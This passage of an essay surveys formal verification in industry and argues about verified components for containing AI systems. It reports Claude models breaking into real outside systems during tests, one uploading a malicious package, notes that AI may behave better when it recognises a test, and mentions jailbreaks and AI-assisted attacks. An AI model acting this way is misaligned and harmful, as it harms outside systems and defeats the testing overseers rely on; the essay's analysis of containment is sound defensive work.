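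Even the count of 32 deployed systems overstates commercial use, because it includes any system that anyone could download. One of them, CoCon, manages the reviewing of conference papers and had served two conferences. The proofs about its core all concerned confidentiality, but during the second conference a bug in its unverified web interface made privacy violations possible. Huang and colleagues could confirm that 21 of the 32 systems were still active.

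### Amazon: from designs to a proved engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, first applied formal methods to designs rather than code. Since 2011 its engineers have described complicated systems in TLA+ and used a model checker to explore them. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) report that AWS had done this for ten large systems by early 2014. In the database DynamoDB, the checker found a bug that could lose data after a particular series of failures and recoveries. The bug took at least 35 steps to trigger, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it. New users needed two to three weeks to learn enough TLA+ to get useful results.

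AWS has used TLA+ selectively. Schwiderski-Grosche (2023), a programme manager there, counted dozens of TLA+ projects over more than ten years, in a company with over 200 services.

Many programmers find TLA+'s mathematical notation unfamiliar, so AWS teams also use P, a language that describes a design as a set of communicating state machines. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes how a team used P to check the design that made S3, Amazon's storage service, always return the latest version of a file. Checking designs also let engineers safely make some systems faster. Using P and TLA+, they reduced the network round trips needed to commit a transaction in the Aurora database from 2 to 1.5.

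Code that implements a checked design can still be faulty. For ShardStore, the software that writes S3's data to disk, engineers wrote a simple reference version of each component and compared it with the real one on random inputs, much as the Cedar team did. ShardStore has more than 40,000 lines of Rust, and the method kept 16 bugs out of production. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* presents this as automated reasoning, although most of it is testing against a specification.

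AWS verifies C code, such as boot loaders and encryption routines, with model checkers that work on the code itself. *Code‐level model checking in the software development workflow at Amazon Web Services* reports that, over four years, verifying code this way took reasonable and predictable effort, and that ordinary developers increasingly wrote the specifications themselves.

Amazon's most ambitious proof concerns the engine that decides whether to allow each request to AWS. The engine handles a billion requests a second, and a wrong answer could expose a customer's data or lock the customer out. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. The team wanted an engine they could improve without changing its answers. Proving the existing Java code correct looked harder than starting again, so they wrote a high-level specification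 and a new engine in Dafny, proved that the engine met the specification, and translated the engine into Java. They kept the Java readable because other teams had to debug and trust it. The work took four years.

The proof doesn't show that the specification matches the old engine, and it doesn't cover the translation into Java. AWS therefore ran both engines side by side on real requests, using only the old engine's answers. *Trillions of Formally Verified Authorizations a day!* (Rungta, 2024) reports more than a quadrillion of these tests over several months. An engineer who had verified an authorization system told Mugnier and colleagues that running the old and new systems in parallel for months exposed seven or eight differences that extensive random testing had missed.

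AWS switched to the new engine in 2024 without incident. Chakarov and colleagues report that it is three times as fast as the old one, while AWS (2024) reports a 65% improvement. The two figures nearly agree if the 65% is a cut in the time per request. A rewrite without any proof might also have been faster than the old engine, but few engineers would risk optimising such a critical component without some way to show that its answers stay the same.

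Most companies could not copy this project. The paper has more than 30 authors, including Rustan Leino, the creator of Dafny. In *Scaling Correctness*, an episode of The BugBash podcast, Marc Brooker argues that investing in correctness early also speeds up delivery at AWS. The examples make this plausible, but Amazon's own staff chose them, and they are success stories without comparisons to similar unverified projects.

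### Why most companies go without

Three groups of researchers have interviewed people who use verification at work. Brugger, Denis and Müller spoke to 30 people at 17 institutions for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) and analysed 29 of the interviews. Nearly all the interviews covered industrial projects, but 21 of the 30 people worked in academia or the public sector, and 17 helped develop tools they used. Mugnier and colleagues interviewed 14 Dafny users who had worked on projects of more than 500 lines. Chiari and colleagues interviewed seven engineers who use Dezyne, a tool from the Dutch company Verum. Dezyne model-checks how components exchange messages and then generates C or C++ code. Verum's management selected the candidates for interview, and a Verum employee co-wrote the paper.

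All these people had already chosen to use verification, so they know its difficulties well but can't say much about why other companies never try it. Li, Lam and colleagues (2026) partly address this question in *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)*. They tried such tools on C++ software at the defence company BAE Systems, whose engineers had no training in formal methods.

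Cost is only part of the reason companies rarely verify commercial software. When Brugger and colleagues asked 29 people when verification is useful, 22 mentioned how critical the software is, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". But the labor required varies enormously. According to Huang and colleagues, verifying parts of s2n, Amazon's encryption library, took more than three person-years for about 700 lines, while the Eurofighter's flight control software took 1.5 person-years for 35,000 lines. The s2n work took about a hundred times as much labor per line, although the two teams proved different kinds of property. Most companies don't check their designs in TLA+ either, even though it takes only weeks to learn.

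Expertise is also scarce. Nineteen of the 29 said that verification requires a lot of it, and Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like seL4's. The shortage is less serious for tools other than proof assistants. SHOLIS, a system that advises on landing helicopters on ships, took 19 person-years of verification effort, and its engineers were trained with a 5-day course in the specification language Z and a 10-day course in SPARK. HCSS's *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, the abstract of a talk about Amazon's engine, reports that many developers working on the same code base were not familiar with formal methods. A few experts can therefore support a larger team, if the company can hire them.

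Unclear requirements are harder to overcome. Eleven of the 29 said that verification works only if the requirements are well defined. Li and colleagues had no written requirements for individual functions at BAE, so they could mostly check only general properties such as memory safety. Business software often has the same problem, and its requirements also keep changing, so somebody has to keep updating the specification. This was easier for Amazon because the required answers stayed the same even though the engine's code changed completely.

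Proofs also need maintenance, a problem that 12 of the 29 raised. One person interviewed by Mugnier and colleagues spent a month restructuring fragile proofs. Code reviews also grew, because a single change could affect the specification, the Dafny code and the generated code. Huang and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that verifying a large new feature of seL4 took less than 10% of the original effort, and that tools rechecked small changes to iFACTS in seconds, compared with three hours for the first run. Maintenance is probably the obstacle shrinking fastest, since AI agents can now repair many broken proofs on their own.

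Many tools also fit badly with the way programmers work. BAE's engineers had little interest in learning an annotation language. When Li and colleagues used the verifier Frama-Clang on a five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9, they had to write seven lines of annotations, partly to show that the loop stops. Analysers that need no annotations produced over 160,000 warnings on the BAE code, 40,000 of them about library code. On a small decoding program with known bugs, two tools found nothing, and a third gave 17 warnings but missed a memory leak.

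Better integration helps. Dezyne's notation resembles an ordinary programming language, and its output is ordinary C or C++. All seven of its users said that formal methods shortened the time to market, though they found complex algorithms hard to express in Dezyne's notation. Yet five of the seven thought that one can assess the quality of a complex system without formal methods, compared with only 42% of the more than 130 experts in a 2020 survey.

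The last explanation is that buyers can't see whether software is correct, and sellers rarely pay when it isn't. Kleppmann calls bugs a negative externality, meaning that the harm falls on users rather than the developer. This explanation fits well with where verification is and isn't used. Intel had to replace its own chips, AWS would lose customers if its engine leaked their data, and regulators require train and aircraft builders to produce evidence of safety. The seller of an office program usually disclaims liability in the licence, and customers can't easily tell which of two such programs has fewer faults. This may change a little in the European Union, where a 2024 directive makes producers liable for injury, property damage and lost data caused by defective software sold from 9 December 2026. Weak incentives and unclear requirements together probably explain most of why commercial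 software rarely uses verification.

### Reliable software without proofs

Software without proofs also turned out to work better than many researchers had expected. In his 1996 paper *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare answered that programmers had done what other engineers do. They reviewed designs, aimed their tests at likely faults, and removed errors from products already in use. They also over-engineered, for example by making a program check its own data and repair inconsistencies as it ran. Hoare thought formal methods had contributed mainly by giving programmers better concepts.

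Fixing errors after release works because users report, and developers repair, the most frequently encountered faults first. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM studied faults in several of the company's large products and found that about a third would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Proving that such a fault is absent would hardly change a typical user's experience.

But this reasoning holds only if failures happen by accident. An attacker deliberately searches for the rare input that causes a failure and can then use it on every machine that runs the program. Hoare's answer still explains why ordinary business software works well enough without proofs, but it is a poor guide for code that reads files from strangers, especially now that AI systems make it easy to search for flaws.

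### What certification gives credit for

In aviation, the developer has to spend heavily on evidence in any case. The standard DO-178C divides software into five levels according to how bad a failure would be. At level A, where a failure could cause a crash, developers must meet 71 objectives. One of them requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, take this line:

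```
if door_closed and speed < 5:
```

It needs at least three tests: one where both conditions are true and, for each condition, one where only that condition is false. Such tests are very expensive across a large program.

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with proofs. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the developer must state and justify every assumption. If the proof is about source code, the developer must also show that the proven property still holds after compilation. Developers must still run some tests on the real hardware. Airbus had already replaced unit tests with proofs for part of the A380's software, under the previous version of the standard.

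This strengthens the financial case for a proof, because the alternative is an expensive programme of tests. According to Huang and colleagues, the teams behind iFACTS, the Eurofighter's flight control software, Lockheed Martin's C130J aircraft and a Dutch tunnel control system all reported measurable savings after introducing formal verification. But DO-333 permits proofs without requiring them, and Kleppmann notes that formal methods are uncommon even among engineers who work on aircraft and medical devices. *Formal Methods From Academia to Practice*, by Huisman, Gurov and Malkis, reports that the automotive standard ISO 26262 does not strictly enforce formal methods either, though some suppliers use them internally.

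Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, has seven assurance levels. The highest, EAL7, requires a formal description of the product's security functions and a proof that the high-level design agrees with it. Evaluators examine and test the code, but nobody has to prove it correct. seL4's proof about its C code therefore goes beyond what any level requires. Vendors also have little incentive to aim for the highest level, because governments in the scheme automatically recognise each other's certificates only at much lower levels.

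### A break-even calculation

A rough calculation shows when a proof is worth its cost. Take a component of 10,000 lines that stays in use for ten years, and assume:

- an engineer costs $200,000 a year;
- upkeep of the proof costs 10% of the original proof each year, which doubles the total over ten years;
- the proof prevents half of the serious failures that would remain after ordinary testing, while the other half come from wrong requirements, hardware or code outside the proof.

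seL4's 20 person-years for 8,700 lines come to about $460 per line. With upkeep, the proof of a 10,000-line component would cost $9.2 million, or $920,000 a year. At a tenth of seL4's rate, it would cost $92,000 a year, and at a hundredth, $9,200. These lower rates are not fanciful. By Huang and colleagues' figures, iFACTS cost at least $40 per line and the Eurofighter software about $9, although both were easier to verify than an operating system kernel.

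The failure rates and losses below are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the product:

| Component | Serious failures per year | Loss per failure | Loss prevented per year | Highest of the three rates at which a proof pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office reporting tool | 1 | $20,000 | $10,000 | a hundredth of seL4's rate |
| Access control for a cloud service | 1 in 50 | $20 million | $200,000 | a tenth of seL4's rate |
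| Flight control | 1 in 100 | $500 million | $2.5 million | seL4's full rate |

This roughly matches where commercial software has and hasn't been verified. At what proofs cost before AI systems wrote them, it was worth verifying flight control software but not an office tool. For a cloud company, it depended on how cheaply its engineers could do the work.

The table assumes that the developer bears the whole loss. If the cloud company's customers bear nine-tenths of it, the proof still saves society $200,000 a year but saves the company only $20,000, so the company should verify its access control only if it can do so at close to a hundredth of seL4's rate.

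AI systems reduce the cost of writing proofs much more than the cost of deciding what to prove. Suppose writing and reviewing the specification costs 5% of seL4's rate, or $23 per line, and AI doesn't reduce this. Even if the proof costs only 1% of seL4's rate, the total is about $55,000 a year. Access control is still well worth verifying if the company bears the loss, but the office tool isn't. For ordinary software, cheaper specifications may therefore matter more than cheaper proofs.

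### Kleppmann's prediction, a year on

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream in software engineering. He expected AI systems to make proofs vastly cheaper. He also thought that demand for proofs would rise as AI wrote more code, since people would rather have a proof than review the code themselves. He suspected that the main obstacle would soon be cultural, because people would not yet have realized what had become possible.

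He was right about the cost. Within a year, AI systems had proved properties of 123 open-source libraries and of the Signal protocol's code, with little of the proof written by people. But AI companies ran these projects on other people's software, so they don't show that the software's own developers have adopted verification. If Signal kept the proof up to date as part of its release process, that would be stronger evidence of adoption.

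The clearest commercial deployments are older than the prediction. AWS's authorization engine went into service in 2024, customers were already using Cedar by then, and people wrote seL4's main proofs by hand. Among the newer work, Microsoft's verified Rust version of its SymCrypt library was still in progress. Lean started shipping verified proof checkers in October 2026, but their users already work with proofs. Anthropic's 16 bug fixes to the Claude Agent SDK affected a commercial product, but nobody has proved that product correct.

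Microsoft, however, replaced its driver verifier with CodeQL, which has wider coverage but proves less. In January 2026, Li and colleagues still described engineers who wanted tools that needed minimal effort and no new notation. An AI agent could write the annotations for them, but it can't supply requirements that nobody has decided on.

Formal verification had therefore not become mainstream by late 2026, at least outside the industries that already used it. That doesn't refute Kleppmann's forecast, which gave no date beyond "the foreseeable future". The forecast looks most likely to come true first for cryptography, file parsers and access control, where the requirements are fairly clear and attackers can do serious damage with a rare bug. It looks much less certain for ordinary business software. The reason is probably practical rather than cultural, since many of those companies would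 struggle to write down what they want proved and would gain little from proving it.

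## The argument that safety-critical AI needs verified components

An office program that fails usually costs its users some time. An AI system that flies a helicopter, doses a patient or runs commands on other people's computers can do far more damage, so some researchers argue that parts of such systems should come with proofs. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems act through ordinary software, and faults in that software can cause serious harm.
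2. Testing and review cannot keep up with the amount of code that AI writes, or with attackers who use AI.
3. A verified component can limit the harm done by a part that nobody can verify.
4. Such components are affordable.

If all four hold, developers of safety-critical AI should put verified components wherever the AI system's output turns into action. Some researchers go much further and want a proof that the whole AI system is safe, which also requires a mathematical description of the world around it. The evidence for the claim about components is much better.

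### How an AI model's output causes harm

A language model produces text, which has no effect until a person reads it or another program uses it to send an email, run a command or move a motor. That program is ordinary software and has bugs like any other.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes several cases in which such bugs put people at risk. In 2011 Jerome Radcliffe showed that he could wirelessly make his own insulin pump deliver the wrong dose. The same year, Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that they could replace all the software in a car without touching it. One of their methods used a song that played normally on a PC but triggered a buffer overflow in the car's CD player. The car's computers could all communicate, so an attacker could get from the CD player to the brakes. In 2015 two researchers remotely disabled the transmission of a Jeep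 on a highway, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

None of these cases involved AI, but an AI driver in that Jeep would have lost control just as a human driver did, however well its developers had trained it. The first premise therefore seems right, but it leaves out harm that faulty software doesn't cause. For example, a chatbot can explain how to make a poison even if the program that displays the explanation has no bugs.

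### Whether testing and review can keep up

AI writes more code than people can read. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. The testers estimated that people would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need two working weeks to read the result.

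AI is also good at reviewing code for faults. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal methods company Galois, reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month with the help of Claude Mythos and other AI models, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this alarming because attackers can run the same kind of search and need only one bug that defenders missed. But the search also helps defenders, since Mozilla can run it on code before releasing it. Like any testing, though, it can't show that no bugs are left.

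Attacks did increase in 2026. Galois mentions attackers who used Claude and GPT models to try to break into Monterrey's water infrastructure, which serves more than five million people. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these are thought to involve AI.

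Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also reported "a marked rise" in attacks that use AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). But the centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than novel, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. The autumn's attacks are strong evidence that defenders have less time. They only weakly support the case for proofs, since most organisations would gain more from installing updates promptly.

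Testing has further weaknesses when applied to AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also argues that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a driver having to intervene probably fails less than once per million miles. This inference is weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million miles. Even then, the result holds only under similar conditions, and other people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. An AI system that can recognise a test may also behave better during it than afterwards.

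The second premise is therefore true of human review, but less clearly true of testing and review by AI.

### HACMS: giving attackers part of the computer

The best evidence that a verified component can confine an unverified one comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA programme of the 2010s. Its researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. A red team, professionals hired to attack a system, then tried to break in. For each attempt, it had six weeks, the source code and all the design documents.

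At the start, the red team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. It could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator and take control. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that the red team could also have crashed the original helicopter or diverted it anywhere.

Each of these aircraft had two computers in the new design. A flight computer kept the aircraft in the air, while a mission computer communicated with the ground station and ran extras such as a camera. On the mission computer, the verified seL4 kernel kept programs in separate compartments. In simplified form, the quadcopter's design was:

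```
ground station <--> radio driver <--> crypto component --> flight computer

^

|

v
                                  Linux: camera and WiFi
```

The crypto component forwards a command to the flight computer only if it can confirm that the command came from the ground station. Nothing else on the mission computer has a path to the flight computer. The designers expected the Linux compartment to have vulnerabilities. Linux can exchange messages with the crypto component but can't read its memory, so a compromised Linux can't steal the encryption keys. These protections depend on seL4 enforcing the boundaries.

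In the second round, the researchers gave the red team root access to the Linux compartment, so it could run any code there with an administrator's powers. After six weeks, the team had not broken out of the compartment or disturbed the flight. When it attacked the quadcopter in mid-air, it destroyed the camera application, but the aircraft flew on. In February 2017, the Little Bird flew a mission in Arizona with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely and the pilot never touched the controls.

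DARPA later took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how a red team hijacked a quadcopter running conventional software by getting in through its camera and overwriting its encryption keys. Nobody at the conference managed to hack the version running verified software.

Boeing's own engineers, who were not verification experts, did most of the work on the helicopter. They first moved the old mission software, unchanged, into a virtual machine on top of seL4, which did not by itself make anything safer. Then they divided the software among several virtual machines with narrow connections between them. Finally, they rewrote the critical pieces as small separate programs and left the camera software on Linux. Developers could use the same steps to contain an AI model in an existing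 product.

These trials are good evidence for the third premise, though the accounts come from the programme's managers and seL4's developers. The red teams had no AI to help them, and although they didn't break in during the six weeks, there may still have been a way in. The proof about seL4 matters more, because even a faster attacker can't get past the kernel's boundaries if the proof's assumptions hold. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody proved the whole system secure. For example, the developers wrote the crypto component in a language that prevents memory errors, but did not prove that it worked correctly. The trials also excluded jamming and faulty hardware.

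The camera was also easy to contain because the helicopter could fly without it. An AI model that pilots the aircraft can't be isolated from the flight computer, because it has to send commands to it, and even legitimate commands can cause a crash. The developers then need a component that checks the commands. HACMS built one of these as well, a verified geofence that overrides the other software if the aircraft is about to leave a defined area. The geofence doesn't stop an AI pilot from crashing the aircraft inside that area.

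### Correct components, wrong configuration

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

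These incidents support the case for containment, because the models' own judgement did not keep the tests harmless. But a verified component might not have helped. If the test machines had been behind a firewall proven to let through exactly the traffic its rules allow, it would still have let Claude out if somebody had set a rule that allowed all traffic.

The HACMS developers had a similar problem. A running seL4 system of that size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and permissions, and a mistake in setting them up can open a path between compartments that the kernel will then faithfully protect. The team therefore used a tool called CAmkES, which generates the detailed configuration from a short description of the components and their connections. It also generates a proof that the configuration allows no connections beyond those in the description. (When Klein and colleagues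 wrote, the proof about the program that sets up this configuration at start-up covered a precise description of that program but not its actual code.)

Someone still has to check that the description is what they want. If it connects the test machine to the internet, CAmkES will generate that connection and a proof that it matches the description. But a person can check a page of boxes and arrows much more reliably than tens of thousands of permissions. The third premise should therefore be that a verified component can limit harm if its configuration is also right, and developers should check the configuration that is actually running.

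### Keeping the verified part small

AI has greatly reduced the effort of writing proofs, as the Signal project showed, but program size still matters. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* applies the quadratic rule from the seL4 work to the amount of code. By that rule, a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years to verify without AI, while ten separate components of 10,000 lines each would take 200 in total. For the 40 million lines of Linux, even an optimistic version of the calculation gives 128 million person-years.

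The quadratic rule is based on very little data, and the essay's forecast that AI would make such work 3 to 10 times faster over the next few years already looks low. Still, the rule may explain why HACMS was affordable, since the team left Linux unverified and used a small kernel to contain it. Klein and colleagues even say they can build some high-assurance systems for less than the cost of traditional testing. The fourth premise seems right for small components with a clear purpose, but not for everything an AI system runs on.

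### Proving that a whole AI system is safe

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the strongest version of the argument in *Provably safe systems*. They think proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system might find every flaw in ordinary defences, but it can't prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little computation. They therefore want machines built so that they can't act without a proof.

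In their scheme, people write the specifications with AI's help, and AI writes the programs along with proofs that they meet the specifications. Neural networks would help discover the algorithms, but the finished programs would generally be conventional code, which is easier to verify. Hardware would enforce the rules. A graphics processor would not run a program without a valid proof. If terrorists tried to use AI to make a virus and spread it with drones, the DNA synthesis machine would require a proof that the sequence was safe, and the drones would require a proof that the flight was safe.

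These proofs differ greatly in difficulty. HACMS has already built a verified geofence for an aircraft, and "stay inside this area" is easy to write down, but nobody knows how to state mathematically that a DNA sequence is harmless. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier problems, such as security, and call it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A computer that met this specification would still let in someone with a stolen password. Tegmark and Omohundro also repeat a story, denied by the US Air Force, that the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000 for 15 years. If it was, verifying the lock would not have stopped anyone who guessed the code.

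Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more flexible scheme called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that, according to the world model, the AI system meets the specification, or at least puts a sound limit on the probability that it doesn't.

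Take an AI model that chooses doses for an insulin pump, with invented numbers:

```
world model:     each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by 1 to 3 mmol/L
specification:   blood sugar never falls below 4 mmol/L
current reading: 10 mmol/L

proposed dose 2 units:  result between 4 and 8   -> accept
proposed dose 3 units:  result between 1 and 7   -> reject
```

The verifier can check the dose without information about how the AI model chose it, so the AI model can be a neural network that nobody understands. The world model doesn't need to predict the patient's exact response, only a range that contains it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, by listing everything a person might do and requiring safety in every case.

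The guarantee fails if the range is wrong, even though the proof is still valid. If the patient has just exercised and each unit lowers blood sugar by 4, the accepted dose brings it down to 2, which is dangerously low.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this risk. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. A pump that makes a decision every five minutes makes 105,120 a year. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 90% chance of meeting the specification all year. The true chance may be higher, because a wrong world model doesn't always lead to a bad dose. But finding ε takes experiments on patients rather than a proof.

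### Objections to the stronger claim

Some harm is very hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute may work until an AI system optimises for it. For example, if "harmful" means that the user later complains, the chatbot can score well by discouraging complaints.

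They reply that it can be easier to write a specification for the whole system than for its parts. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but it is possible to specify that a car must not hit anybody. This makes the specification easier to word, but the proof still has to cover the case in which the camera misses a pedestrian, so part of the problem moves into the world model. One of their own examples, a specification for an AI doctor, begins, "Precisely diagnose diseases based on the presenting symptoms of the patient", which describes the goal but is still far from a formal specification.

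They also argue that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to their approach. This is only partly right. Training needs some kind of score, but a tester can recognise a harmful answer without a definition of harm. Testing is therefore possible in some cases where proof isn't, though it provides weaker evidence.

Proofs about the physical world are even harder, especially in biology. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine can never make anything harmful, one would have to predict what any sequence might do in a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a deliberately minimal genome. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, which are far more complicated. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic says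 that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

One could instead prove that a machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, which Dalrymple and colleagues count among the easier early projects. This would be a useful theorem about software and sequences of letters, but it wouldn't cover new pathogens, which people fear an AI system might design.

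Dalrymple and colleagues have two general replies to the charge that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, since people can test explicit assumptions, but it doesn't show that anyone can write a good enough world model. The second is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This reply seems weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can often try several, while a safety proof has to cover every plan.

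Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. A customer also can't easily tell whether a machine, or a chatbot on a distant server, is the one described in its proof. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that checks proofs itself, and Dalrymple and colleagues add sensors that erase secret keys when somebody tampers with the hardware. These measures would make cheating harder, but inspectors would still have to check that factories built the hardware as designed. Ammann lists as an open problem how to give outsiders good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in question.

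Most of these objections hardly affect the claim about components. "Linux cannot send commands to the flight computer" is a statement about memory and messages, so proving it doesn't require defining harm or simulating a body. It does depend on the hardware and the configuration, but engineers can test those. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to develop formally verified software, but says it isn't a substitute for work on AI safety. That seems right, because a well-contained AI model may still give terrible advice through the channel its developers intended.

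### ARIA changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple started. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, resembled the guaranteed safe AI approach. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through a gatekeeper that checks each system's safety.

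In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had advanced faster than expected. ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million investment in specialised AI systems, because ordinary ones would probably soon have many of the abilities needed, and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating them was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. The case for the firewall drew on HACMS, whose founder, Kathleen Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

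In May 2026, the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, published a plan with a different aim. AI now writes software much faster than people can check it, and the programme wants to close that gap with AI-written proofs, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. A gatekeeper also gives little protection if people can get equally powerful AI without it, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, the original plan had counted on the possibility that dangerous AI would not become openly available.

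Most of the work ARIA now plans tests the claim about components. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. It still hopes to extend its methods to energy grids and medical devices, and its change of course was not a response to researchers showing that guaranteed safe AI was impossible.

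## Choosing and verifying the software around an AI model

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to read customers' files, run code to analyse them, and pay refunds. Ordinary software turns the AI model's output into actions, isolates the agent from other programs, and performs the model's arithmetic. Engineers can already verify some of this software.

### Keeping programs and customers apart

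A malicious file could cause the agent to write harmful code, so the shop should assume that any code the agent runs might steal the password for the payment service. The shop should run that code in a separate compartment, as the HACMS team did with the helicopter's camera software. Kernels that enforce such compartments, like seL4, are called separation kernels.

*A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) describes a proof that divides isolation into three properties: no operating system can read memory it doesn't own, none can modify such memory, and none behaves differently because of another's state. The third property rules out leaks that the first two allow, such as one customer's program detecting how much memory another's is using without reading or changing any of that memory.

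Most shops would rent a virtual machine in the cloud, where a hypervisor lets several customers share one physical computer. In June 2026, according to InfoQ (2026), Amazon made its Graviton5 servers generally available with a verified hypervisor component called the Nitro Isolation Engine. Each virtual machine uses its own memory addresses, which a table translates into real ones. Address 5 might mean real address 812 for the shop and 90 for another customer. If a bug mapped both customers' addresses to 812, each could read the other's data. Only the Isolation Engine can change these tables, and the rest of the hypervisor must request changes through a small set of calls. As long as the engine rejects unsafe requests, a bug elsewhere in the hypervisor can't expose customers' data.

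*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes how the team wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust and proved it correct in Isabelle. The proofs show that the calls they cover follow their specification, always finish and never misuse memory. They also show that an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private data of the others unchanged. For confidentiality, the team proved that an outside observer can't tell apart two runs that differ only in one machine's private data, except through information the machine is allowed to release.

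The definitions and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 in 2026. They cover creating, running and shutting down virtual machines, but Chong, Dockins and colleagues list managing PCI devices, such as network cards, and virtual interrupts as future work. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. The hardware assumption is a serious one because processors have repeatedly leaked data between programs through shared caches. The proofs cover one component of Nitro, so Saidi's description of it as the first formally verified cloud hypervisor is too broad. Amazon plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs.

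Writing a kernel in Rust doesn't remove the need for such a proof. In *TickTock*, Rindisbacher, Johnson and colleagues tried to verify isolation in Tock, a Rust operating system for small devices, and found several bugs that broke it. Many of them let a malicious application take over the whole system.

### The gate in front of the agent's tools

Isolation doesn't stop the agent from misusing a connection it is supposed to have, such as the one to the payment service. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* therefore recommends treating the AI model as untrusted and checking its actions outside it. In AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, a gateway between the agent and its tools can refuse every call that no Cedar policy permits. A simplified policy for the shop might be:

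```
permit refund
when   user.role == "support"  and  amount <= 100
```

The role comes from a signed login token, which the AI model can't change. The amount comes from the AI model, so the policy has to limit it.

Because Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests, a tool called Cedar Analysis can turn policies into formulas and prove facts about every possible request. For example, it can prove that a policy permits nothing because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, the old version refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and the new one refuses them only for orders above 200 units. The new version allows more, such as a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition units, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter.

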